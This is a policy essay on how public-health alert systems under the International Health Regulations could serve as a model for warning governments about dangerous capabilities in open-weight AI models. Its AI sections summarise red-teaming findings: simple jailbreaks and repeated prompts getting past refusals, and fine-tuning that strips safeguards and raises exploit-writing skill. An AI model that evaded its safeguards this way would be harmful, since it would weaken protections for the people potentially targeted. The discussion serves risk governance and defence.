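# Public-health alerts and international notification as models for warning governments about dangerous AI capabilities

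## Why a warning about downloadable weights has to reach many governments

A capability warning is a notice to governments, or others who can reduce the harm, that an AI model can do something dangerous. It may go out before anyone has been harmed. Public health has long used similar warnings. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks, and national networks send urgent alerts to doctors and laboratories. Several writers have suggested that AI governance should borrow from these arrangements, and models that anyone can download are the hardest test of that suggestion.

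After a developer publishes a model, people may spend months downloading it, altering it and sharing the altered versions, until there are copies on machines in many countries. Someone may then discover that the model can give serious help with an attack, for example by writing code that breaks into a common program or coaching a novice through a step in making a pathogen. This finder may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. Nobody can recall the copies or has a list of who holds them, so the finder can only warn people, and has to work out whom to warn.

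### What publication gives away

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. There are good reasons to publish weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it staying the same unless they change it.

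The same freedom removes most of the developer's means of control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, request filters, and bans on abusive users all depend on controlling access to the model. These safeguards run on the company's servers, separately from the model, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The developer can delete the original files, but people can keep copying the ones already downloaded and running them on private systems that no one monitors. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

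The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the owner can patch the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or switch it off. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A hosting company can also see misuse as it happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, passing intelligence to authorities in some cases. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off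 the copies that people download or see how they are used.

### Fine-tuning, and what release tests can miss

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will also decline them at first, but this protection is weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI found a similar weakness in a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. When that model refused a task, a few repeat attempts were enough to get it to comply.

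Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove refusals. It can also strengthen skills that were weak in the released version, so tests of that version can understate what the model can do after fine-tuning.

OpenAI took this problem seriously before releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a proper risk assessment has to cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the model themselves, acting as an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but without the means to build such a model from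 scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist question sets. In one set, it had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string.

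The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on one of four main tests but trailed it on the other three, and it remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. The cybersecurity training had very little effect. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of five simulated networks without hints. On OpenAI's own scale for dangerous capabilities, "High" in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered gpt-oss fell below High in both fields, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

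The study was careful, and unusual in attacking the model rather than only testing how it answered harmful questions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged its gaps: small training sets, simple tools, no examples of real undiscovered software flaws, and no equivalent attacks on the rival open models used for comparison. They also saw a weakness in judging each release against existing open models, because a series of small improvements could bring open models to High without any single release looking like a jump. They warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach that level.

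In cybersecurity, the situation changed within about a year. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both versions share the same base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's account of the difference: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is the training a model gets after its base has learned from bulk text. People who download the weights do the same kind of work when they fine-tune a model, usually on a far smaller scale.

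Japan's AI Safety Institute then measured the effect of the extra training by testing the models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A grading tool ran each piece of attack code that a model submitted and scored it from 0 to 16, where 16 means that the attacker can run any code they like. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 and GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. Claude Opus 4.8, a hosted model, averaged 5.22.

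These figures should be discounted somewhat. The tests ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that contains an attack in a real browser, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses of the flaws. Z.ai is also a full laboratory, and an outsider with GLM-5.2 and a seven-figure budget might not have achieved the same improvement. Still, GLM-5.3 shows that further training can add a lot to a model's hacking skill, although the gpt-oss result had suggested that it adds little. A reassuring test at release therefore covers only one version of a model, under the best methods its testers had at the time.

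### A capability is not an incident

A capability is a lasting property of a set of weights, so it can exist for months without causing an incident. For example, Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

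Perhaps it does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to warn. An attacker running a private copy leaves no record with the developer, it takes a long time to work out who did what in a cyberattack, and a month is a short time. In any case, a warning should arrive before the event.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues for raising the alarm before harm occurs where the time to intervene is short, where severe and irreversible harm is likely if no one acts, and where no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Downloadable weights fit the last condition almost perfectly. Whether they meet the other two depends on the capability, so whoever discovers it would have to make the case each time.

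### What a warning can still do

A warning cannot retrieve released weights, so its useful recipients are defenders, meaning bodies that can reduce the harm. A software maintainer can patch the flaw that the model can exploit. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests more strictly, a health ministry can check its laboratories and stocks, and police and intelligence services can watch for signs of use. Defenders differ by hazard, and a warning that reaches only AI specialists will miss most of them.

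There is some evidence from cybersecurity that a head start helps defenders. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with strong hacking skills, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and called this lag preparation time. Once open-weight models have a capability, that time is over, and defenders have only until someone makes serious use of it.

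Japan's institute has proposed a more modest use. Security teams never have time to fix every flaw, so they could consider a model's demonstrated successes when deciding what to patch first. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better choices.

Most of these measures are national. An attacker in one country can run the weights in a second against a hospital in a third, and only the hospital's own government can order it to prepare. A finder who tells one government, even the most powerful, protects only the places that government can reach. Few governments can be counted on to discover the problem themselves in time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, describing very strong cyber capabilities for an open model. On 2 October Japan's institute, which had tested GLM-5.2, reported that the ability to write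 advanced attack code had spread to open models only to a limited extent. The American assessment was on the open web, and the Japanese institute corrected its account within four weeks. But Japan has a capable testing body, which most countries lack.

### The health rules as a model, and five stages for comparing cases

The need to tell many governments about a danger that started in one place has drawn writers on AI to the IHR. Jon Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, cites the regulations and nuclear-accident treaties as proof that triggers agreed beforehand, named co-ordinators and fast channels save time. Ngaire Woods (2026), in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, values the regulations as a framework in which countries can report an outbreak without fear of reprisal, though she grants that it is flawed. Gomez and colleagues borrow a narrower part, the short list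 of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report whatever the number of cases. Even this analogy is a little loose, because one case of smallpox is an event with a patient, while an AI model's test score is a step removed from any event.

Whether the comparison holds depends on details that are easier to see if every medical or digital case is divided into the same five stages: trigger, verification, decision to alert, distribution and follow-up. GLM-5.3 has already gone through some version of each stage.

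The trigger is the condition that creates a duty to report or prompts a decision to alert. In an outbreak, it might be a single diagnosis. With GLM-5.3, the first signal came from the developer, Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered the high hacking scores Z.ai reported and its tiered access programme, which let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments.

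Verification means checking that the capability is real, before or while others hear of it. It can miss a real capability. In the first run by Japan's institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. The logs showed that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working code it had written for them earned nothing. The institute changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, and the average rose to 8.34. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70, and CAISI, which took the best of three attempts, got about 9.8. The close agreement among three bodies with different interests is better evidence than any of the scores alone. The institute concluded that a low score under one set of conditions does not prove that the ability is absent.

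Next, somebody has to decide whether to issue the alert, weighing the harm a false alarm would do and the chance that the message will help attackers. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar decision on a smaller scale when they published. They described their training methods only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

Distribution covers who receives the warning, through what channel and in how much detail. CAISI and Anthropic both posted their findings about GLM-5.3 publicly. This makes them available to everyone, including attackers, but doesn't ensure that any particular ministry reads them. Other warnings circulate widely but name no model and are too general to help a software maintainer patch anything. For example, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United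 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

Follow-up after a warning means checking whether recipients got it and acted, correcting it when better tests come in, and saying when the danger has passed. For downloadable weights, that final notice may never come, because copies persist and people keep training them. A patch can permanently fix one flaw, but people can still use the model that found it to look for others.

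## The International Health Regulations: what countries must notify, and how fast

The International Health Regulations are the closest thing in public health to a worldwide duty to warn. They bind almost every country, set a time limit in hours, and rely on an office in each country that WHO can reach day or night. They specify the trigger more exactly than any of the other four stages, but they still leave the main judgement to the government on whose territory the event began, and that government often has the most to lose from reporting it.

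### From three diseases to any hazard

European governments began making quarantine treaties in the nineteenth century, hoping to keep out disease without delaying shipping more than necessary. WHO's members merged these agreements into the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. By 1981, with smallpox eradicated, a country had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

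A short list of named diseases makes it clear what countries must report, but it can't cover a disease that no one has seen before. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new virus, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries the following year. Chinese officials disclosed little about it for months. The Regulations did not require them to disclose more, because SARS was not one of the three listed diseases. WHO's members had been revising the rules since 1995 without much urgency. After SARS, they agreed on a new text by May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007.

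The 2005 text covers all hazards. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) notes that it defines disease as any illness or medical condition, whatever its source, that does or could threaten human health. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists contaminated food, natural disasters, chemicals and radiation among the hazards covered, as well as infections. An "event" includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a contaminated shipment may be notifiable before anyone has fallen ill. This is the nearest the Regulations come to a warning about a capability, although an occurrence still happens at a particular time and place.

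Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security* that once countries had to look beyond three diseases, they needed a procedure for recognising what to report. That procedure is Annex 2 of the Regulations, a one-page flowchart that every country is supposed to apply in the same way.

### Who reports, and when the clock starts

Article 4 requires each country to have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. The focal point sends urgent messages to WHO on the country's behalf. It also passes WHO's messages to hospitals, ports and other departments, and gathers information from them. WHO has its own contact points that countries can reach at all times, and both sides must confirm their contact details once a year.

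In 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments that added a second role, the National IHR Authority, which co-ordinates how a country carries out the rules. The focal point mainly handles communications, and many countries had nobody responsible for the wider job. One body may fill both roles, and China has assigned them to its National Disease Control and Prevention Administration.

A focal point can report an event only after someone notices it, so Annex 1 lists the capacities that a country must build to detect and assess events. Local health services should be able to spot more illness or death than expected for the time and place, and report it upwards immediately. The next level, such as a province, confirms the report and decides whether it is urgent. National officials should be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours.

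Article 6 sets out the central duty. A country must notify WHO of every event on its territory that "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern, within 24 hours of assessing it. The word "may" sets a low bar, since the country is reporting only a possible emergency. WHO's Director-General decides later whether it is one. The country must also report any health measures it has taken, and after notifying WHO it must keep sending details such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and what help it needs.

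The 24 hours for notifying WHO start only when the assessment is done, so the rule's common description as a 24-hour rule is a little misleading. If news of a strange infection takes five days to get from a hospital to the national office, the office then has 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify WHO. WHO may therefore not hear until about the eighth day, even if the office meets both deadlines. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) adds the two periods together and describes the rule as 72 hours from detection.

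In WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments, India, New Zealand and the United States backed adding a 48-hour limit on assessing events to Article 6, starting when the focal point receives the information, and Russia and Malaysia backed similar wording. The final text leaves Article 6 without any such limit, and the 48 hours remain in Annex 1 as a capacity that countries must develop. An AI evaluator bound by the same wording could test a model for weeks before its 24 hours to notify began.

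Three further articles deal with cases that do not fit neatly:

- **Article 7** applies when a country has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event on its territory that may amount to an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source". It must give WHO all the relevant public health information. The wording is wide enough for a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.
- **Article 8** is for uncertainty. A country may know too little to complete the flowchart, or may have an event that falls short of notification. It should still keep WHO advised and consult it about what to do. WHO generally may not pass such information to other countries unless the danger grows or spreads, which makes an early, tentative call less risky for the caller.
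- **Article 9.2** concerns dangers abroad. A country that receives evidence of a risk outside its territory must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if the risk could spread disease internationally.

The last of these applies only where the risk appears in people, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. A country that merely suspects an outbreak next door, from satellite pictures or intelligence, has no duty under this article to report it. The article is therefore a narrower precedent than it first appears for cases where someone in one country discovers something dangerous in an AI model published in another.

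### The Annex 2 flowchart

Events enter the flowchart by one of three routes. The first is for smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A country must notify even a single case of these diseases, and no further analysis is needed because the regulations treat any case as unusual and potentially serious.

The second route is for diseases that have spread fast across borders before but also occur routinely in some places. They include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, the haemorrhagic fevers Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and others of special concern to a country or region, such as dengue. Countries must always assess an event involving one of these diseases using the four questions below. A country that has cholera every year may not need to notify an outbreak of it.

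Everything else that might be of international concern takes the third route, including events whose cause nobody knows. These go through the same four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

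A yes to any two of the chart's questions is enough to require notification. The result for events that fall short is provisional. In the version of the chart that Bahrain's Ministry of Health reproduces, it reads "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information arrives.

Under this rule, a country must report a serious and unusual event even if it poses no threat to any other country. The drafters preferred that WHO receive too many reports rather than too few. The fourth question is about how other governments will behave. If a country expects its neighbours to close their borders, that strengthens its duty to tell WHO, but it also gives the country more reason to keep quiet.

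The 2024 amendments changed these rules very little. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks each change to the old text. In Annex 2, the negotiators added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause as a leading example of events that countries must assess using the four questions. The older phrase about unknown causes already covered such clusters, so the addition mainly gives countries less excuse to hesitate, and it does not make the clusters automatically notifiable. The negotiators added COVID-19 to neither list and left the questions and the two-yes rule unchanged.

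A change in Article 8 may matter more in practice. Under the new wording, a country "should" keep WHO advised when it is unsure, rather than "may". This is still weaker than the "shall" of Article 6, but an official who wants to call WHO about an event that is only partly understood can now cite wording that recommends it.

### A contaminated drug, 2008

By December 2011, WHO's secure website for governments listed 24 events that the United States had reported under the new rules, according to Kohl and colleagues. Half concerned influenza. The rest included botulism, an oil spill and contaminated heparin. The heparin case is a good test of the new rules because it involved no infection and the old rules would not have covered it.

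Hospitals routinely use heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, for instance during dialysis. Early in 2008, American patients began having sudden, severe reactions to it, and some died. Investigators traced the reactions to a contaminant in an ingredient from China. WHO issued an alert about affected material in the United States and Germany, where manufacturers had begun recalls.

Heparin is on neither disease list, so the event took the third route. It was serious because patients had died from a routine treatment, and unexpected because hospitals had no reason to suspect an established drug. Meeting two criteria meant that the United States had to notify.

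The answers to the other questions strengthen the case but take more interpretation. The third answer is yes if "spread" includes shipment as well as person-to-person transmission, because the contaminated ingredient was going to factories in several countries and patients in Germany were also exposed. The fourth is probably yes too, because regulators tend to block imports of a drug ingredient when they learn it is killing people.

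The heparin case is a useful comparison for downloadable weights because officials gave notification of a hazard in a product that was already in several countries when they understood the danger. But manufacturers could recall the heparin, which developers can't do with weights that others have downloaded.

### Who signs off a notification

The Regulations require a country to notify "by way of" its focal point, but they do not give the focal point the power to decide whether to notify. Each country chooses who makes that decision. The British government's guidance, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), describes one arrangement in unusual detail.

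The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is the focal point for the United Kingdom and its overseas territories, and no other body may write to WHO on these matters. When a laboratory confirms a case of one of the four listed diseases, UKHSA seeks sign-off from the Department of Health and Social Care and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. If a case is only strongly suspected, UKHSA may discuss it with WHO while it waits for the laboratory result.

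For any other event, UKHSA makes the first judgement with its own disease experts. If the event is in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland or an overseas territory, it works with the health authority there. When they conclude that the event is notifiable, they write a formal notification explaining why. The ministry signs off the notification, which goes to WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

Scientists must therefore assess the event and a ministry must approve the notification within one day. The ministry must also approve informal messages about events that fall short of notification. The guidance sets no separate time limit for the ministry and provides no way around a refusal. In a country with a well-run health service, approval probably adds a few hours. Elsewhere, a notification can stop at this step without anyone noticing.

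### Do focal points agree on what to notify?

WHO paid for a test of whether countries would reach the same decision from the same facts. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked 193 focal points to judge ten invented events, and 142 did so between November 2009 and January 2010. Respondents answered the four questions for each event and then said whether their country should notify. Seven public health experts did the same exercise, and any answer that at least five of them gave became the standard.

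The experts thought that five of the ten events were notifiable and four were not. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock and very rarely people. On the five notifiable events, a median of 82% of focal points agreed with the experts. On the four non-notifiable events, the median was 51%, about what guessing would produce. The focal points tended to report too much, and the typical one would have notified seven of the ten events.

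Nearly all respondents could tell from common sense that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, and that an accident with blast and burn injuries would not spread to another country. They had the most trouble with the question about international spread. One scenario described a pneumonia that had killed health workers, which might have been the start of another SARS or might have stayed within the hospital. Respondents had to guess at the politics of other governments to answer the question about travel and trade. 64% of focal points broke the two-yes rule at least once, giving a verdict that did not follow from their own answers.

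Haustein and colleagues did not think the over-reporting mattered much while notifications were rare, and they recommended fuller guidance with clearer definitions. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) also called for more prescriptive criteria and for training the people who report.

The larger doubt is how well a questionnaire predicts behaviour. Ticking "yes" on an anonymous form doesn't put a country's tourism at risk, and respondents may have thought over-reporting the more respectable mistake. Shortly before the survey, WHO had found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information. If officials favour notifying in a survey but WHO hears little from them in practice, the flowchart is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The researchers suspected weak surveillance, poor communication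 within countries, and politics.

### What holds notifications up

A later survey supports that suspicion. For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), Packer, Halabi and colleagues invited all 196 focal points to answer 56 questions in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. They received 121 replies, 16 of them partial.

Some 96% of focal point staff said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO, but many reported institutional obstacles. More than 35% said that officials in other ministries had to clear a notification, and only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve the focal point. Over 10% said their country had no system for keeping the office reachable at all times, which is Article 4's most basic requirement.

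Packer and colleagues also asked what affected how promptly a country notified. The most common factor, cited by 53% of respondents, was concern about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries. Lack of authority to notify was a factor for 41%, damage to the country's image for 40%, and harm to tourism or trade for 33%. Only 5% admitted ever deciding against notifying a potential emergency. One explained the decision as "maybe fear of its impact".

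Of the focal points, 69% said they usually notified within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. At least a quarter therefore reported routinely missing the one deadline in Article 6. The officials were describing their own performance, so the true figures may well be worse.

### Measuring the steps before notification

None of this covers the time between the start of an outbreak and the authorities hearing of it. A separate target, known as 7-1-7, gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak after it begins, one day to report it to a public health authority, and seven more to complete the first steps of a response, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public. The one-day report differs from the 24-hour notification in Article 6 because it goes to whichever health authority is responsible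 for acting, which may be a district office, and need not involve WHO.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials reconstructed the dates from their records, then met to agree on what had caused delays. Only 11 events (27%) met all three targets. The median time to detection was six days, but the slowest took 157. The median time to report an event was less than a day.

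Performance varied widely by disease. Six of 11 haemorrhagic fever outbreaks met the full target, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease did. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Reporting delays occurred most often at district or provincial level.

Two larger studies have since covered events from January 2024 to June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 in Liberia.

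| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Liberia, 2024–25 | Thailand, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 134 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 71% | 85% |
| Reported within 1 day | 71% | 98% | 73% |
| First response complete within 7 days | 49% | 59% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 43% | 50% |

The studies in the table selected events differently, so their results don't show a trend. In the first study, officials chose events that represented their countries' main risks and had usable records, whereas the Thai study included many routine outbreaks. The Thai percentages also leave out events with missing dates, and only 827 of the 1,435 events had enough data to judge all three targets. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* found timings for only 58 of 134 events in Cambodia. Countries probably keep better records of the outbreaks they handle well,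 so the real results may be lower.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) brings together these three studies and two others, from South Sudan and Zambia, covering 1,680 outbreaks. It reports that no health system meets the target every time, and that half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving towards it. Although the Alliance promotes the target, its conclusion is modest enough to be credible.

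Together with the survey of focal points, these results show that the worst delays come at the start and end of the reporting process. Clinics can take weeks or months to recognise an outbreak, and national governments hesitate before notifying WHO. The reporting in between is comparatively quick. A shorter notification deadline would not help clinics recognise outbreaks sooner, and it would do little about governments' hesitation if the cause is a ministry that prefers to wait.

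### Why the rules bind, and whom

WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its member states, adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that object in time. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* describes the International Health Regulations as binding on all members "that do not affirmatively opt out". A treaty, by contrast, normally binds a state only after that state has signed and ratified it, which often means a vote in parliament. The Regulations had 197 parties by the end of 2025, in large part because members did not have to take these steps to be bound.

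The Regulations are binding but weakly enforced. A country that fails to notify faces no penalty under them, and arbitration is available only if the states in a dispute have accepted it. During the talks on the 2024 amendments, the United States and the European Union wanted a stronger way of checking compliance. The negotiators settled on a committee of all the parties, which must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" under the new Article 54 bis.

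The opt-out system came under strain when eleven governments rejected those same amendments, which the Assembly had adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to object, because a 2022 change had cut the time for objecting from 18 months to ten. The eleven were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

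Seven of the eleven states (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) objected only because their constitutions or treaty procedures required steps that they could not finish in time. Austria called its rejection preliminary, and Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to make one. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time. These cases suggest that ten months is too short for some parliaments, and that a faster route to binding rules may bring more objections.

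The other four rejections look political. Argentina cited the legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel referred only to "current circumstances", and Italy and the United States gave no reasons in their notes. They seem to have shared a worry that WHO would intrude on national sovereignty. But the amendments hardly change the duty to notify, so it is hard to see how they would intrude there.

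The amended rules as a whole took effect on 19 September 2025, with further exceptions. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 change and so kept the longer timetable, which meant the 2024 amendments were not due to apply to them until September 2026. Eight more countries, including France and South Africa, asked for extra time to adjust their laws.

The countries that rejected the amendments remain bound by the older version, which differs little on notification. They must still assess events using the same four questions and report within 24 hours. They don't have to set up a National IHR Authority, and the weaker wording, that they "may" keep WHO informed when they are unsure, still applies to them. A more awkward problem could arise if the Director-General declares a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm that the amendments created and these countries have not accepted.

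The United States started this round of amendments by sending WHO a broad package of proposals in January 2022, and it later backed the 48-hour limit on assessment. But it rejected the final amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

Leaving WHO is separate from leaving the Regulations. A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, and the Holy See and Liechtenstein both are. Article 64 lets a non-member that has become a party withdraw by giving six months' notice, and nothing in the final provisions ends a party's duties because it has left WHO. On that reading, the United States is still a party to the older version and must keep notifying until it withdraws from the Regulations themselves.

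But the drafters do not seem to have considered a member leaving WHO. Article 64 was written for non-members that joined the Regulations by telling the Director-General they accepted them, which the United States never did. Its lawyers could argue that the Regulations bound it through WHO's constitution and stopped doing so when its membership ended. The first reading, that the United States remains bound, fits the text better because the text contains no automatic exit, but the Regulations do not settle the point.

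If the second reading prevailed, the United States would have no duty to notify WHO of an outbreak on its own soil, and no right to the confidential information that WHO sends to the parties. Other countries would still have to report infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from the United States under Article 9.2, but WHO would learn of American outbreaks only after they had crossed a border.

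## How WHO checks unofficial reports: Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Governments that fear for their trade or reputation may notify late or not at all, so the drafters of the 2005 Regulations gave WHO a way to learn of outbreaks from other sources. Article 5.4 requires WHO to gather information itself, and Article 9.1 lets it use reports from newspapers, doctors, other governments or anyone else. Under the older rules, WHO officially had to rely on what countries notified, which left it in a weak position when rumours of SARS came out of southern China.

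This power also changes what a government gains by keeping quiet. If WHO will probably hear of an outbreak anyway, officials who withhold a notification gain some time but lose the chance to be the first to explain the event. How much time they gain depends on how soon WHO hears and what it can do without their help.

### Looking for outbreaks in the news

Most disease surveillance counts the cases that clinics and laboratories report. Event-based surveillance instead looks for outbreaks in news, rumours and other unofficial reports. It can be quicker, since a local newspaper may cover several strange deaths before any laboratory has a diagnosis, and it works even where clinics report cases poorly. But it also picks up a great deal of irrelevant material.

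ProMED began in 1994 as an email list for infectious disease specialists, and a professional body in the United States still runs it. Readers send in reports, moderators who know the field choose which to post and add comments, and anyone can read the posts.

The Canadian government built the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in the late 1990s, working with WHO. Its software collects news articles in several languages and discards duplicates, and analysts read what remains. For years it was one of WHO's main sources of early signals. In 2019, Canadian managers began to require senior approval before analysts could send alerts to subscribers abroad, and the alerts stopped. GPHIN's analysts noticed the reports from Wuhan at the end of that December and told officials in their own government, but they sent no international alert. The approval requirement had confined GPHIN's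 warnings to Canada, much as the need for ministry approval can hold up a notification.

WHO's own platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), draws on many such feeds, including ProMED. WHO (2025) describes it as a free service that health ministries use to find relevant items on websites, social media and other public sources, which the authorities must then verify. More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations use it, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025). In October 2025 the EIOS team launched a second version, built with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (EIOS, 2025). WHO has also been adding radio monitoring. Morgan (2025) describes software that transcribes FM and online stations and searches the text for signs of disease, using speech models adapted to African languages. This could matter in places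 where people discuss deaths on local radio long before newspapers report them.

Software and analysts then have to discard nearly all of this. Esther Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes* gives WHO's monthly averages from about 2022. Each month, staff scanned 60,000 pieces of information, found 1,000 relevant signals, and highlighted 40 of these for WHO's emergency programme. This work yielded 35 new events a month. By 2026 the volume was far larger. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) now prints a weekly count, and the table adds two later weeks from the issues for early July and mid-August.

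| Week in 2026 | Raw signals | Assessed in detail | Escalated for action | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 10–16 August | 627,661 | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Over the three weeks, about one raw signal in 250,000 led to a verified event. That ratio depends as much on how signals and events are counted as on outbreaks themselves. WHO/Europe's *2025* reports 56 new events from just over 110,000 items in half a year, or about one in 2,000. WHO's headquarters now scans roughly ten times as much in a week as it once did in a month, but these figures don't indicate that it finds more events. They also can't show how many real outbreaks the filters discarded.

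The signals that remain after screening are varied. In the June week they included cholera, an undiagnosed disease in Africa, contaminated infant formula, a mass death of seals and a missing radioactive source.

### Asking the government

Under Article 9.1, WHO first assesses an unofficial report by ordinary epidemiological standards. Before acting on the report, it must consult the government of the country where the event is reportedly happening and try to obtain verification. WHO may keep its source's identity secret only where it can justify doing so, so a doctor who tips it off has no guarantee of anonymity.

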